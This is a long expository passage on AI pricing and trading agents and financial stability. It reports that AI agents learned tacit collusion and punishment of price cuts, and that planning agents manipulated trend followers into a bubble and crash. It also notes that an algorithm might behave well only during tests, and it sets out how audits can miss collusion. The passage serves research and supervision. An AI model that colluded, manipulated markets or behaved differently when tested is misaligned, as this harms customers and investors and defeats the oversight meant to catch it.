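Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, placed learning agents in a simulated market with two firms. In every period, each agent chose one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible states, and its table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. The agents could not communicate. A session normally ended when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

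They measured the outcome by how far profits had moved from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm once the agents have settled. πᴺ is the profit when each firm sets the price that maximizes its current-period profit, given the other's price, and πᴹ is the profit when a single owner sets both prices. The formula equals 0 under full competition and 1 under full collusion.

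Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered Δ moderately. Having a firm enter and leave the market at random reduced collusion most, bringing Δ below 60%.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might have failed to discover that a price cut would pay. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents' behavior had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn the most in that period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, and the two prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than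 95% of cases. The agents had learned to punish price cuts, although no one had programmed them to. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight the agents gave to future profit, so that the threat of punishment mattered little, Δ fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of what remained.

The same test is useful even to a supervisor who isn't concerned with collusion, because it measures how a group of agents responds to a shock. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut. The first reaction was therefore larger than the shock, a feedback gain above 1 for that round. But in 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible starting points. A gain above 1 in one round does not guarantee a cascade, since the agents may react differently once prices have moved.

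Checking all 225 starting points is a very powerful search, but it is possible only because the market is so small. A real stock market has too many states to list, let alone test.

### Objections to the pricing experiments

The agents learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if firms change their prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. They also object that the competitors all commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and starting time, even though the first alternative pricing rule considered in the paper outperforms it. They think this much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement, which is already illegal.

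Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Profits in their experiment began to rise long before the agents settled, and a firm could train its agent privately before using it. To test how much of this training would carry over, they paired agents that had each learned with a different partner. Δ initially fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with somewhat lower profits. They also found that a competitor could gain very little by exploiting agents that had finished learning. They left open whether it could exploit them earlier, which is when den Boer and colleagues' objection is strongest.

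The objection about time is much weaker in finance. If a period lasts one second, 850,000 periods take about ten days. Synchronisation is also easier to imagine when firms rent their agents from the same supplier, which may give them all the same program and settings without any agreement among the firms. It would still be odd for all of them to keep using a program that a simple rival rule could beat.

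A different objection is that some of the supposed collusion is only bad learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes obtained high prices from Q-learning agents that had no memory of past prices, and from others that valued only current profit. Neither kind would benefit from punishing rivals. In a reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) attributed the result to how those agents explored. Asker and his colleagues had given them very high starting estimates of what each action would earn. Such an agent tries an action, finds that it earns less than estimated, and moves on to another until the estimates have fallen to realistic levels. It never tries actions at random.

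The reply compared the two methods in a market where each unit costs 1 and customers will pay up to 2. Agents without memory that started from high estimates settled on prices well above cost. With random exploration, the same agents almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that had a memory and gave enough weight to future profits still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits with random exploration. The forced-cut test showed that these agents punished price cuts, but it found no punishment among the agents that had merely learned badly.

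Both punishment and bad learning occur and lead to high prices, and studies of real prices, such as those at German petrol stations, usually cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters in court, though less to customers, who pay the high price either way. A remedy for one would not fix the other, since forbidding agents to remember their competitors' prices would prevent punishment but do nothing about bad learning. The starting values in a table could also decide whether a market was competitive, which is uncomfortable because a manager would probably regard them as a technical detail.

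### Language-model agents and the wording of their instructions

A language-model agent doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, because its model has already learned from large amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such agents into almost the same market. In each of 300 periods, the agent received its cost, the prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperating with the competitor or punishing it, or that the competitor was also a program.

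The researchers ran GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version added a reminder not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that a price below the competitor's will usually sell more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but with the profitability reminder prices were much higher and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Someone reading the two versions would probably not have guessed which was worse for customers.

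Fish and colleagues also estimated how each agent's price was related to both agents' prices in the previous period. With the reminder about profitability, a change of 1 in the agent's own last price went with a change of 0.48 in its next price, and a change of 1 in the competitor's last price went with a change of 0.10. With the other wording, the figures were 0.28 and 0.02. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that if both firms' prices fell by 10 cents, they would still be about 6 cents lower one period later under the first wording and 3 cents lower under the second. The disturbance shrinks quickly under both wordings, but a sentence or two of ordinary English roughly doubled the share that remained after each period. The estimates describe correlations in normal play and have fairly wide margins of error, so they are a poor guide to how the agents would respond to a large shock.

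Some of the agents' notes contained plans to avoid a price war, more often under the wording that led to higher prices. This suggested that the plans helped raise prices, but a model's written reasoning may not drive its actions, so the researchers tested the link. They returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. A supervisor could use this kind of experiment, which is impossible with people, to find out whether a trading agent's stated reasons affect its trades.

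An attempt to correct the behaviour by changing the instructions failed. In theory, agents that care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues added to the milder wording a statement that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the addition, and the agents expressed concern about price wars in their notes 1.8 times as often. The researchers speculate that mentioning later profit may have drawn attention to the future. Asking the model about collusion did not help either, as ChatGPT said it would not lead a seller to collude with others.

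In auctions, the wording of the agents' instructions strongly affected how much they colluded. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid far below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they bid close to the full value and made 0.6%.

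Later work suggests that the pricing result extends beyond one model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the wording that had produced near-monopoly profits. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. On Calvano's measure, average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so the newer model still colluded, but less than GPT-4 had with the same wording. In a follow-up paper, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a different type of experiment, in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. Without communicating directly, firms with a lasting memory divided the market, each specialising in some of the goods.

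### Agents that trade

Traders in a financial market can gain by colluding when they know something that others don't. Suppose several traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110. If they all buy heavily, the price jumps towards 110 and leaves little profit. If they all buy cautiously, the price rises slowly and they all earn more, but each is tempted to buy a little faster than the rest. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put learning agents in this position and found that they sustained the higher profits without agreement, communication or intent.

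They did so in two ways. In the first, which resembles the punishment in the pricing experiments, a price move that suggests someone has traded too aggressively triggers aggressive trading by the others. The second occurs when there is a lot of random trading. An agent buys heavily, loses money through bad luck, and drops that strategy. It never learns that the strategy would have been profitable on average, so the agents end up with only cautious strategies. Goldstein (2026), presenting the work at the European Central Bank's forum, labelled the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid, meaning that it was harder to trade without moving the price, and made prices a worse guide to what assets were worth.

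Finance professor Thierry Foucault and his colleagues at HEC Paris ran a similar experiment with algorithms that set the price of an asset. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), a conference panel transcript, he reported that the algorithms typically stopped learning before they reached the most competitive price. He added that their behavior is easy to describe but very hard to predict or explain. Inspecting the code of such agents may therefore not be enough to justify approving them.

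None of these agents does any elaborate planning. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three researchers as the earlier trading study, adds agents that anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. Their market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who have too little capital to correct every mispricing. The planning agents learned to buy aggressively together, which started a bubble, and then to sell together, which ended it with something like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026) describes this as manipulation of the trend followers.

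Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a market cascade. The trend followers create a feedback loop, and the planning agents learn to use it. Suppose the trend followers' feedback gain is 0.5. If the planning agents push the price up by 2%, the trend followers' buying brings the total rise to 4%, and the planning agents can sell to them near the top. Those sales reverse the trend, and the trend followers then amplify the fall as they amplified the rise. A supervisor who measured the gain at 0.5 would correctly conclude that the loop dies out by itself, but there would still be a bubble and a crash. The result depends on the arbitrageurs being short of capital, since well-funded ones would probably sell before the bubble grew.

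### A run on an investment fund

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, reports the experiment that bears most directly on the bank runs that worry supervisors. Several agents hold shares in an investment fund, and each decides independently whether to redeem (take its money out). The fund's investments vary in condition, which economists call the fundamentals. If the fundamentals are weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If they are strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do, so the outcome depends on what the investors expect of one another.

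The researchers ran this game once with Q-learning agents and once with language-model agents. All the Q-learning agents redeemed, even when the fundamentals were strong. The language-model agents never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong, but at middling levels some redeemed and some stayed, in proportions that were hard to predict. In an interview (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), the researchers explain that they measure fragility by how many investors redeem when the state of the economy doesn't justify it. By that measure, the Q-learning agents were far more fragile.

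The *hot stove effect* explains the Q-learning agents' behavior. It is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Redeeming pays a small, certain amount. Staying usually pays more, but it pays nothing if the fund defaults.

The update rule shows how this goes wrong. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Suppose also that only the immediate payoff counts and that α is 0.3. If the estimate for staying starts at or below 2, it can never exceed 2. Each default multiplies it by 0.7, so two in a row bring it to at most 0.98, which is less than redeeming pays. Two defaults in a row will happen sooner or later. From then on the agent redeems, and it learns about staying only from its rare random trials. An estimate that is too low can therefore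 last forever, whereas one that is too high gets corrected because the agent keeps staying and sees the true results.

Anand and colleagues contrast this result, in which the agents are stuck with an outcome that is worse for all of them, with the pricing experiments, in which the agents coordinated on something that made them all richer. The run also differs from the loop in a flash crash because the default risk in the game does not depend on what other investors do. The hot stove effect could therefore drive out an agent investing alone. When all the agents leave together, much of the reason may be that each has separately learned the same wrong lesson, without copying the others.

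The language-model agents did not show the effect because they did not learn from their payoffs. Their difficulty was predicting what the others would do. The researchers used another language model to classify, from each agent's written reasoning, what it expected the other investors to do. When fundamentals were middling, identical agents with identical instructions formed different expectations, and redeemed or stayed accordingly. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the instructions favoured neither. As fundamentals improved, more agents expected the others to stay.

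As a remedy, theory also suggests giving each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals, so that it has some basis for guessing what others will do. An investor whose reading shows weak fundamentals can infer that others have probably seen weak readings too, and will leave. When the researchers gave the language-model agents such private readings, the agents' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning agents didn't respond to the readings, because their behaviour depended on their experience in training.

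It is less clear whether this makes the fund safer. A fund manager can plan better for investors who behave predictably. But agents that all take the same action will leave together when the readings are bad, and a fund that could have survived losing half its investors might not survive losing all of them.

Language models may not stay immune to the hot stove effect either. The immunity holds for agents that do not learn from their own losses. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' study carried notes from one period to the next, and some form of memory has since become standard in language-model agents. An agent that wrote "the fund defaulted, avoid it" in its notes could keep avoiding the fund even if it had become safe.

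### What a failure to find a cascade can support

One fair experiment in which agents of some kind collude or join a run is enough to disprove the claim that such agents cannot do so. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real market, where there are more participants, more kinds of information and people who step in.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. In the redemption game, a supervisor who had tested only language-model agents, with a fund in good condition, would have seen none of them redeem and might have concluded that AI investors do not run on sound funds. But when Q-learning agents played the same game with the same goal, every investor ran. Similarly, a laboratory that had tried only the second wording in the auction experiment would have reported that language-model bidders hardly collude.

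*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader has a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. The models herded less than people had, relying more on their own hints. But when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, the models could be brought to herd, because following the crowd is sometimes profitable. Most firms will want their trading agents to maximise profit, so this less reassuring result is probably more realistic.

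On the same panel as Foucault, Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described an informal test in which language models assessed seven thinly disguised financial episodes from the past century, including the Great Depression. The models generally underreacted to the real crises and overreacted to trivial events. An agent's calm in a crisis is therefore hard to interpret, because it may steady the market or may reflect a misjudgment. An agent that overreacts to small news adds unnecessary selling.

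An experiment can also miss a harmful pattern because it has too few runs. Fish and colleagues used 21 runs for each wording. That many runs will miss a pattern about 11% of the time if it appears in one run out of ten, and 81% of the time if it appears in one out of a hundred. It is easy to add runs, but they don't help if the pattern appears only with a different model, instruction or game.

The Q-learning agents in the redemption game would make a good planted flaw for a laboratory's tests, because they are known to run. If a test market produces no run even with them in it, then seeing no run with a firm's own agents is little evidence that those agents are safe. If it does produce one, the researchers can put in the firm's agents, vary the wording of their instructions, mix different models, and force one agent to sell, as Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price. If none of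 these tests caused a run, they would support a claim limited to the model version, instructions and kind of market tested. That claim would lapse, and the tests would have to be repeated, whenever the supplier updated the model or the firm changed even a sentence of the instructions.

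## Field data on pricing algorithms and audits for collusion

Records of real prices can show how algorithms behave among real competitors and customers, which laboratory markets can't. But firms choose whether and when to use an algorithm, and they seldom announce it. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017.

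### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a public office in real time. The researchers therefore had detailed price records, but no list of the stations that had bought the pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that such lists rarely exist for any industry.

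The researchers had to infer adoption from the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study with two others, explain the method in a summary of the same title. For each station, the researchers measured how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors' changes, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a lasting change. If at least two of a station's four weeks fell within a month of each other, they classed the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which agrees with the vendors' own publicity. The test would have accepted other dates, so this agreement is good support for the method.

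Stations that adopted the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit. An ambitious manager, for instance, might buy the software and also run the station better. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters was promoting the software. They used only the part of each station's adoption that this share could predict, which should have little to do with the individual manager.

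On this estimate, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. That alone would not show weaker competition, because the software might forecast demand better. But better forecasting should also help a station with no local competitor, and Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had one. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the rise was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in these fully automated markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

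In a working paper of the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) add that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted. An official who tested the software at one station per town would have found no harm. Neither would one who tested it at every station but stopped after ten months. Firms usually introduce trading agents one at a time and for a short trial. This caution is sensible for other reasons, but such a trial has almost no power to detect an effect that depends on everyone adopting.

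### Doubts about the estimate

The classification of stations is the weakest part of the study. A station that changed owners might show two sudden changes in the same month without having bought any software, while a station whose software priced much as the old manager did would be missed. Speed of response was also one of the four measures used to classify stations, so adopters would be expected to match price cuts quickly, but this doesn't explain why they responded differently to cuts and rises.

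A 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28%. The estimate in the 2021 version was 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. That version used three measures instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average effect of 9%. In all versions, margins rose only when every local competitor adopted a pricing algorithm, so that finding looks more reliable than any of the percentages.

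The stations and their brands also chose when to adopt. Using the brand's share removes the influence of the individual manager, but it works only if headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins. A headquarters that rolled out new software in 2017 could easily have told its stations to discount less that year.

Petrol is an unusual product because it is nearly the same everywhere, and the German reporting rule gives every pricing program its competitors' prices almost immediately. The rule that made the study possible may therefore also have made coordination unusually easy. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software firm or petrol brand in the study. They also could not see which program each station used, and two stations with the same vendor might charge similar prices because one program sets both. Clark and Ershov recommend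 that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software in use.

### Rent-setting software in the United States

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that helps American landlords set rents. In 2022 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, showed how the software worked, and legal experts said its method could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters then sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The US Department of Justice also sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents.

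RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. It must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align prices among competitors, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. A court approved the deal in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. The renters' case ended in the autumn, with federal court approval of settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Some public cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys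 general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and injunctions.

No court has decided whether the software raised rents. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) records that the landlord LivCor settled without a trial, a finding or an admission. A large payment may reflect guilt or only the cost and risk of a trial, so the settlements are weak evidence either way. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites research that associates the use of common rental software with higher rents, but landlords who buy such software may own buildings in areas where rents were rising anyway. The petrol researchers tried to overcome the same difficulty by using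 the brands' decisions.

The rent cases concern a common vendor that pools its customers' confidential data. The RealPage settlement cuts off the pooled data, but a similar order would not have affected the agents that Calvano and colleagues trained, which had no such link and each learned only from the prices and profits it observed. The two cases also carry different cascade risks, because firms that follow one vendor's recommendation are herding on a shared signal, while programs that learn to respond to one another's price cuts form a feedback loop. German petrol stations could have had either problem or both.

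### Regret

Lawsuits and field studies look for harm that has already happened. Some computer scientists have proposed that sellers instead show, from their own records, that they are not colluding. Like an assurance that no cascade will occur, this approach tries to certify a negative, and its proponents state exactly what a pass means.

Their method rests on *regret*, which is how much more a seller would have earned with a different pricing rule if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did. Suppose a shop buys an item for $2 and can charge $4, $7 or $8. Its sales and profits on quiet and busy days would be:

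| Price | Sales, quiet day | Profit, quiet day | Sales, busy day | Profit, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 10 | $20 | 20 | $40 |
| $7 | 0 | $0 | 15 | $75 |
| $8 | 0 | $0 | 10 | $60 |

The shop charges $4 on each of five quiet days and $8 on each of five busy ones, and earns $400. The best single price for all ten days, $7, would have earned $375, so the shop has no regret measured against the best single price. But if it had charged $7 whenever it charged $8, it would have earned $15 more on each busy day, or $75 in total, which averages $7.50 a day over the ten days.

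The $7.50 is the shop's *calibrated regret*, also known as swap regret. To calculate it, one goes through the prices the seller used and asks, for each, whether some other price would have paid better on the same occasions. In symbols,

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, u is the profit in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "$7 instead of $8".

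The shop's failure to undercut on busy days is suspicious. A seller maximizing only its own profit, and taking its competitors' prices as given, would have charged $7. The shop may have kept its price higher because of an understanding, spoken or learned, that undercutting leads to a price war. The regret calculation leaves out such a price war because it holds competitors' prices fixed. An agent that keeps its price high only to avoid a price war therefore shows high regret, even if the high price is more profitable in the long run.

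### Auditing a seller's own data

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed requiring every pricing algorithm to pass a test for low calibrated regret. They preferred this to reading the algorithm's code, which reveals little about how a neural network behaves, and to running the algorithm on simulated inputs. Simulations can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a program might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did for emissions.

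The audit uses data the algorithm records in real use. In each round, the seller logs the price it posted, the amount it sold, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the available prices. The auditor doesn't need the code or the competitors' prices, but must estimate what would have sold at prices the seller did not post, so the algorithm must try every price now and then, at random. If it posts $7 in only 5% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at $7 twenty times. The estimate is right on average, though noisy when some prices are rare.

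The seller bears the burden of proof. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and the margin grows when the seller has explored too little. A seller with too little data therefore fails even if it is innocent. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below a chosen threshold r will pass with a stated probability, such as 95%. A seller whose regret is at least 2r, even on the most favourable plausible assumption about its costs, will fail with the same probability. Few of the assurances a supervisor receives have known error rates like these.

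The amount of data that guarantees this is very large:

T = ln(2k²/α) × 2 × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

In this formula, k is the number of price levels, P is the highest price, α is the permitted chance of error, and m is the smallest probability with which the algorithm posts any price. With five price levels up to $1, a threshold of 5 cents, a 5% chance of error, and at least a 1% chance of each price, the formula gives about 1.4 billion rounds, or 45 years at one round a second. This is a worst case, and less data may be enough in practice, but the audit suits large online markets better than petrol stations.

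*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the need for the seller to post every price. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest demand that the data allow. If the shop in the example charged $7 on busy days, sold 15 items and never tried $8, the auditor would assume that it could have sold 15 at $8, and would count $15 of regret a day against it. The shop could clear itself by trying $8 occasionally. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can also estimate the probabilities from the posted prices, without asking the seller to disclose them.

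The refined audit can still pass a colluding seller, because the auditor may not know the seller's costs. A high price may reflect collusion or high costs, so the auditor uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, double the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor had to allow for a cost as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, and the seller passed. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. Wholesale petrol prices are easy to look up, but the equivalent for a trading agent is what its owner believes an asset is worth, which is much harder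 to check.

A pass also covers only the period in the records. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and an honest one, and gets the honest one. The seller passes the audit, and Hartline and colleagues say it should. They prove that nobody can use observable data alone to judge the algorithm itself, rather than what it did on one occasion. This limit may be acceptable for prices, because a seller that colludes next year will probably fail next year's audit. It is serious for cascades, because the supervisor wants to know what the agents would do in conditions that have not yet occurred.

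### High prices without threats

If every seller in a market has low calibrated regret, prices approach the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if only one of two sellers does. In their simplest market, production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets the customer, and customers will pay up to 1. Competition should push the price close to zero. One seller uses a learning method that guarantees low regret whatever the other does. The other draws its price at random from a fixed list each round and never reacts to its competitor, so it can't make threats.

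Prices still end up high. Suppose the second seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it wins the customer whenever the other price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller undercuts the learner half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. The average price paid is the sum of the two profits, 0.375.

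A better choice of random prices raises this further. In numerical calculations with up to 200 price levels, the average price was about 0.74 and each seller earned about 0.37. The random prices are set so that the learner earns almost the same at any price from about 0.36 to 0.98, so it gains almost nothing by lowering its price. The theorems guarantee a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but they apply to any low-regret learner and to any competitor that earns at least as much as it would by picking prices at random. If the learner has low calibrated regret and the other seller has chosen its random prices well, neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program.

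The learner would pass Hartline's audit, since 0.5 was the best reply to random prices. The random seller would fail, because with the learner at 0.5 it could have earned about 0.49 a round by always charging 0.49, which gives it a regret of roughly 0.37. Actually charging 0.49 every round would be a mistake, because the learner would soon undercut it. Hartline and colleagues reply that an audit of both sellers would catch the one responsible. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) supports both sides, finding that low swap regret brings prices down when both firms have it, but not necessarily when only one does.

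An audit can thus certify a defined property of one seller's conduct but not the price that customers pay. Assurance about the price also does not grow in proportion to the number of sellers audited. In a market of two, auditing one seller gives no guarantee about the price, and auditing both gives a strong one. A supervisor who can inspect domestic firms but not foreign ones in the same market probably faces the same limitation.

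Even an audit with complete coverage may miss collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a form of profitable coordination in which each seller's own prices look just as they would under competition, and only the relationship between sellers' prices differs. Tests of price levels flag this conduct no more often than honest pricing, so a clean result should not change a supervisor's level of suspicion. Regret tests did not separate the two either, because the coordination added no regret beyond what honest sellers already had. The paper proposes estimating how many independent decision-makers a market contains, which would also be useful to a supervisor worried about herding.

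### From prices to cascades

An audit for low regret cannot rule out a cascade, because every agent in a bank run could pass it. A depositor who withdraws because everyone else is withdrawing has made the best choice available, and so has a trader who sells early in a crash. It would be more useful to measure how much each agent adds to the market's feedback gain, though the audited records may not include any large falls in price.

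Field studies of prices have a similar limit. The German estimates are averages over many stations and weeks, most of them uneventful. If the software had tripled margins during one chaotic week in three years, the average margin for the whole period would have risen by only 1.3%, too little to notice beside an effect of 15%. A study of averages can detect a steady overcharge, but it provides very little evidence about behaviour in rare conditions, whether or not such conditions occurred during the period.

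Field data also arrive late. The software spread in 2017, but the first working paper appeared in 2020 and the published article in 2024. By then the stations may have been using quite different programs. The researchers could detect adoption only because the software changed prices in visible ways and the law made every price public. Most financial markets publish prices and volumes without identifying which orders came from agents. Unless firms disclose their agents, a supervisor can't tell whether a calm market contains many or none, so the calm isn't evidence of how agents behave.

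## Simulated markets and system-wide stress tests

A researcher who simulates a market knows which orders come from AI agents and can stage a crash as often as necessary. The usual tool is an *agent-based model*, which simulates each participant separately and produces the overall outcome from their interactions. The participants may be banks, funds or households as well as trading programs.

### How a fire sale runs

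The modeller gives each participant a balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes, and a rule for deciding when to buy or sell. The modeller then introduces a shock, such as a fall in prices. Each participant applies its rule, and the software adds up the orders and calculates how far they move the price. The new price changes everyone's balance sheet, and the next round begins. The run ends when no participant needs to trade.

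Take three funds that each hold £100 million of the same bond, partly bought with borrowed money. Their own capital is £20 million, £25 million and £50 million. Each fund may hold bonds worth at most five times its capital, and a fund above that limit sells bonds and repays debt until it is back at the limit. Every £10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. The shock is a 5% fall in the price. In millions of pounds, the first two rounds are:

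| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and capital at the start | 100 and 20 | 100 and 25 | 100 and 50 |
| After the 5% fall | 95 and 15 | 95 and 20 | 95 and 45 |
| Most it may hold | 75 | 100 | 225 |
| **Sale in round 1** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| After a further 2% fall | 73.5 and 13.5 | 93.1 and 18.1 | 93.1 and 43.1 |
| Most it may hold | 67.5 | 90.5 | 215.5 |
| **Sale in round 2** | 6 | 2.6 | 0 |

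Fund A loses a quarter of its capital and has to sell £20 million of bonds, which lowers the price by another 2%. That fall pushes Fund B over its limit too. In round 2 the two funds together sell £8.6 million, and the price drops a further 0.86%. If the simulation continues, the sales shrink each round, and the price ends about 9% below where it started.

The feedback gain is higher in round 3 than in round 1 because B is now selling as well. In round 1, a 5% fall leads to a further 2% fall, a gain of 0.4. In round 3, a 0.86% fall leads to a further 0.54% fall, a gain of about 0.63. An official who measured the gain only in round 1 would have underestimated it for round 3.

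A conventional stress test applies the 5% fall to each fund separately. In that test, no fund fails and only A has to sell. B could absorb a fall of up to 6.25% without selling, yet in the simulation it sells about £10 million. The conventional test misses B's sales because it treats the price as given, although A's sales help to set it.

The outcome also depends on the rules the modeller wrote. After the shock, C could more than double its holding of bonds, but its rule does not require it to buy. If the rule had made C buy £20 million of bonds whenever the price fell by 5%, C would have bought everything A had to sell, and there would have been no second round.

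### What central banks use the models for

*Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveys how central banks and similar institutions have used these models. Payment systems were one of the first subjects. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, most of the work has concerned financial stability, including failures that spread from bank to bank, fire sales by investment funds, and the effect of mortgage limits on house prices. The models vary greatly in size. One from Hungary's central bank represents all of the country's four million households.

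Many of these studies test a policy by running the same simulated market with and without it. In an Austrian model, a ban on short selling (betting on a fall in price) reduced everyday volatility but increased the risk of extreme losses. A tax on transactions made crashes rarer but raised volatility. In a model from the Bank of England, flash crashes became more common as the fastest traders sped up. In another Bank of England model, of funds that invest in company bonds, spreading investors' withdrawals over a longer period reduced the effect of a shock. A supervisor can use results like these to decide which conditions belong in a conditional claim, but not to estimate how often a cascade will happen.

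### Asking firms what they would do

The decision rules are often the hardest part of such a model to justify. For its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked real firms how they would react instead of writing rules for them. About 50 took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds) in 2023.

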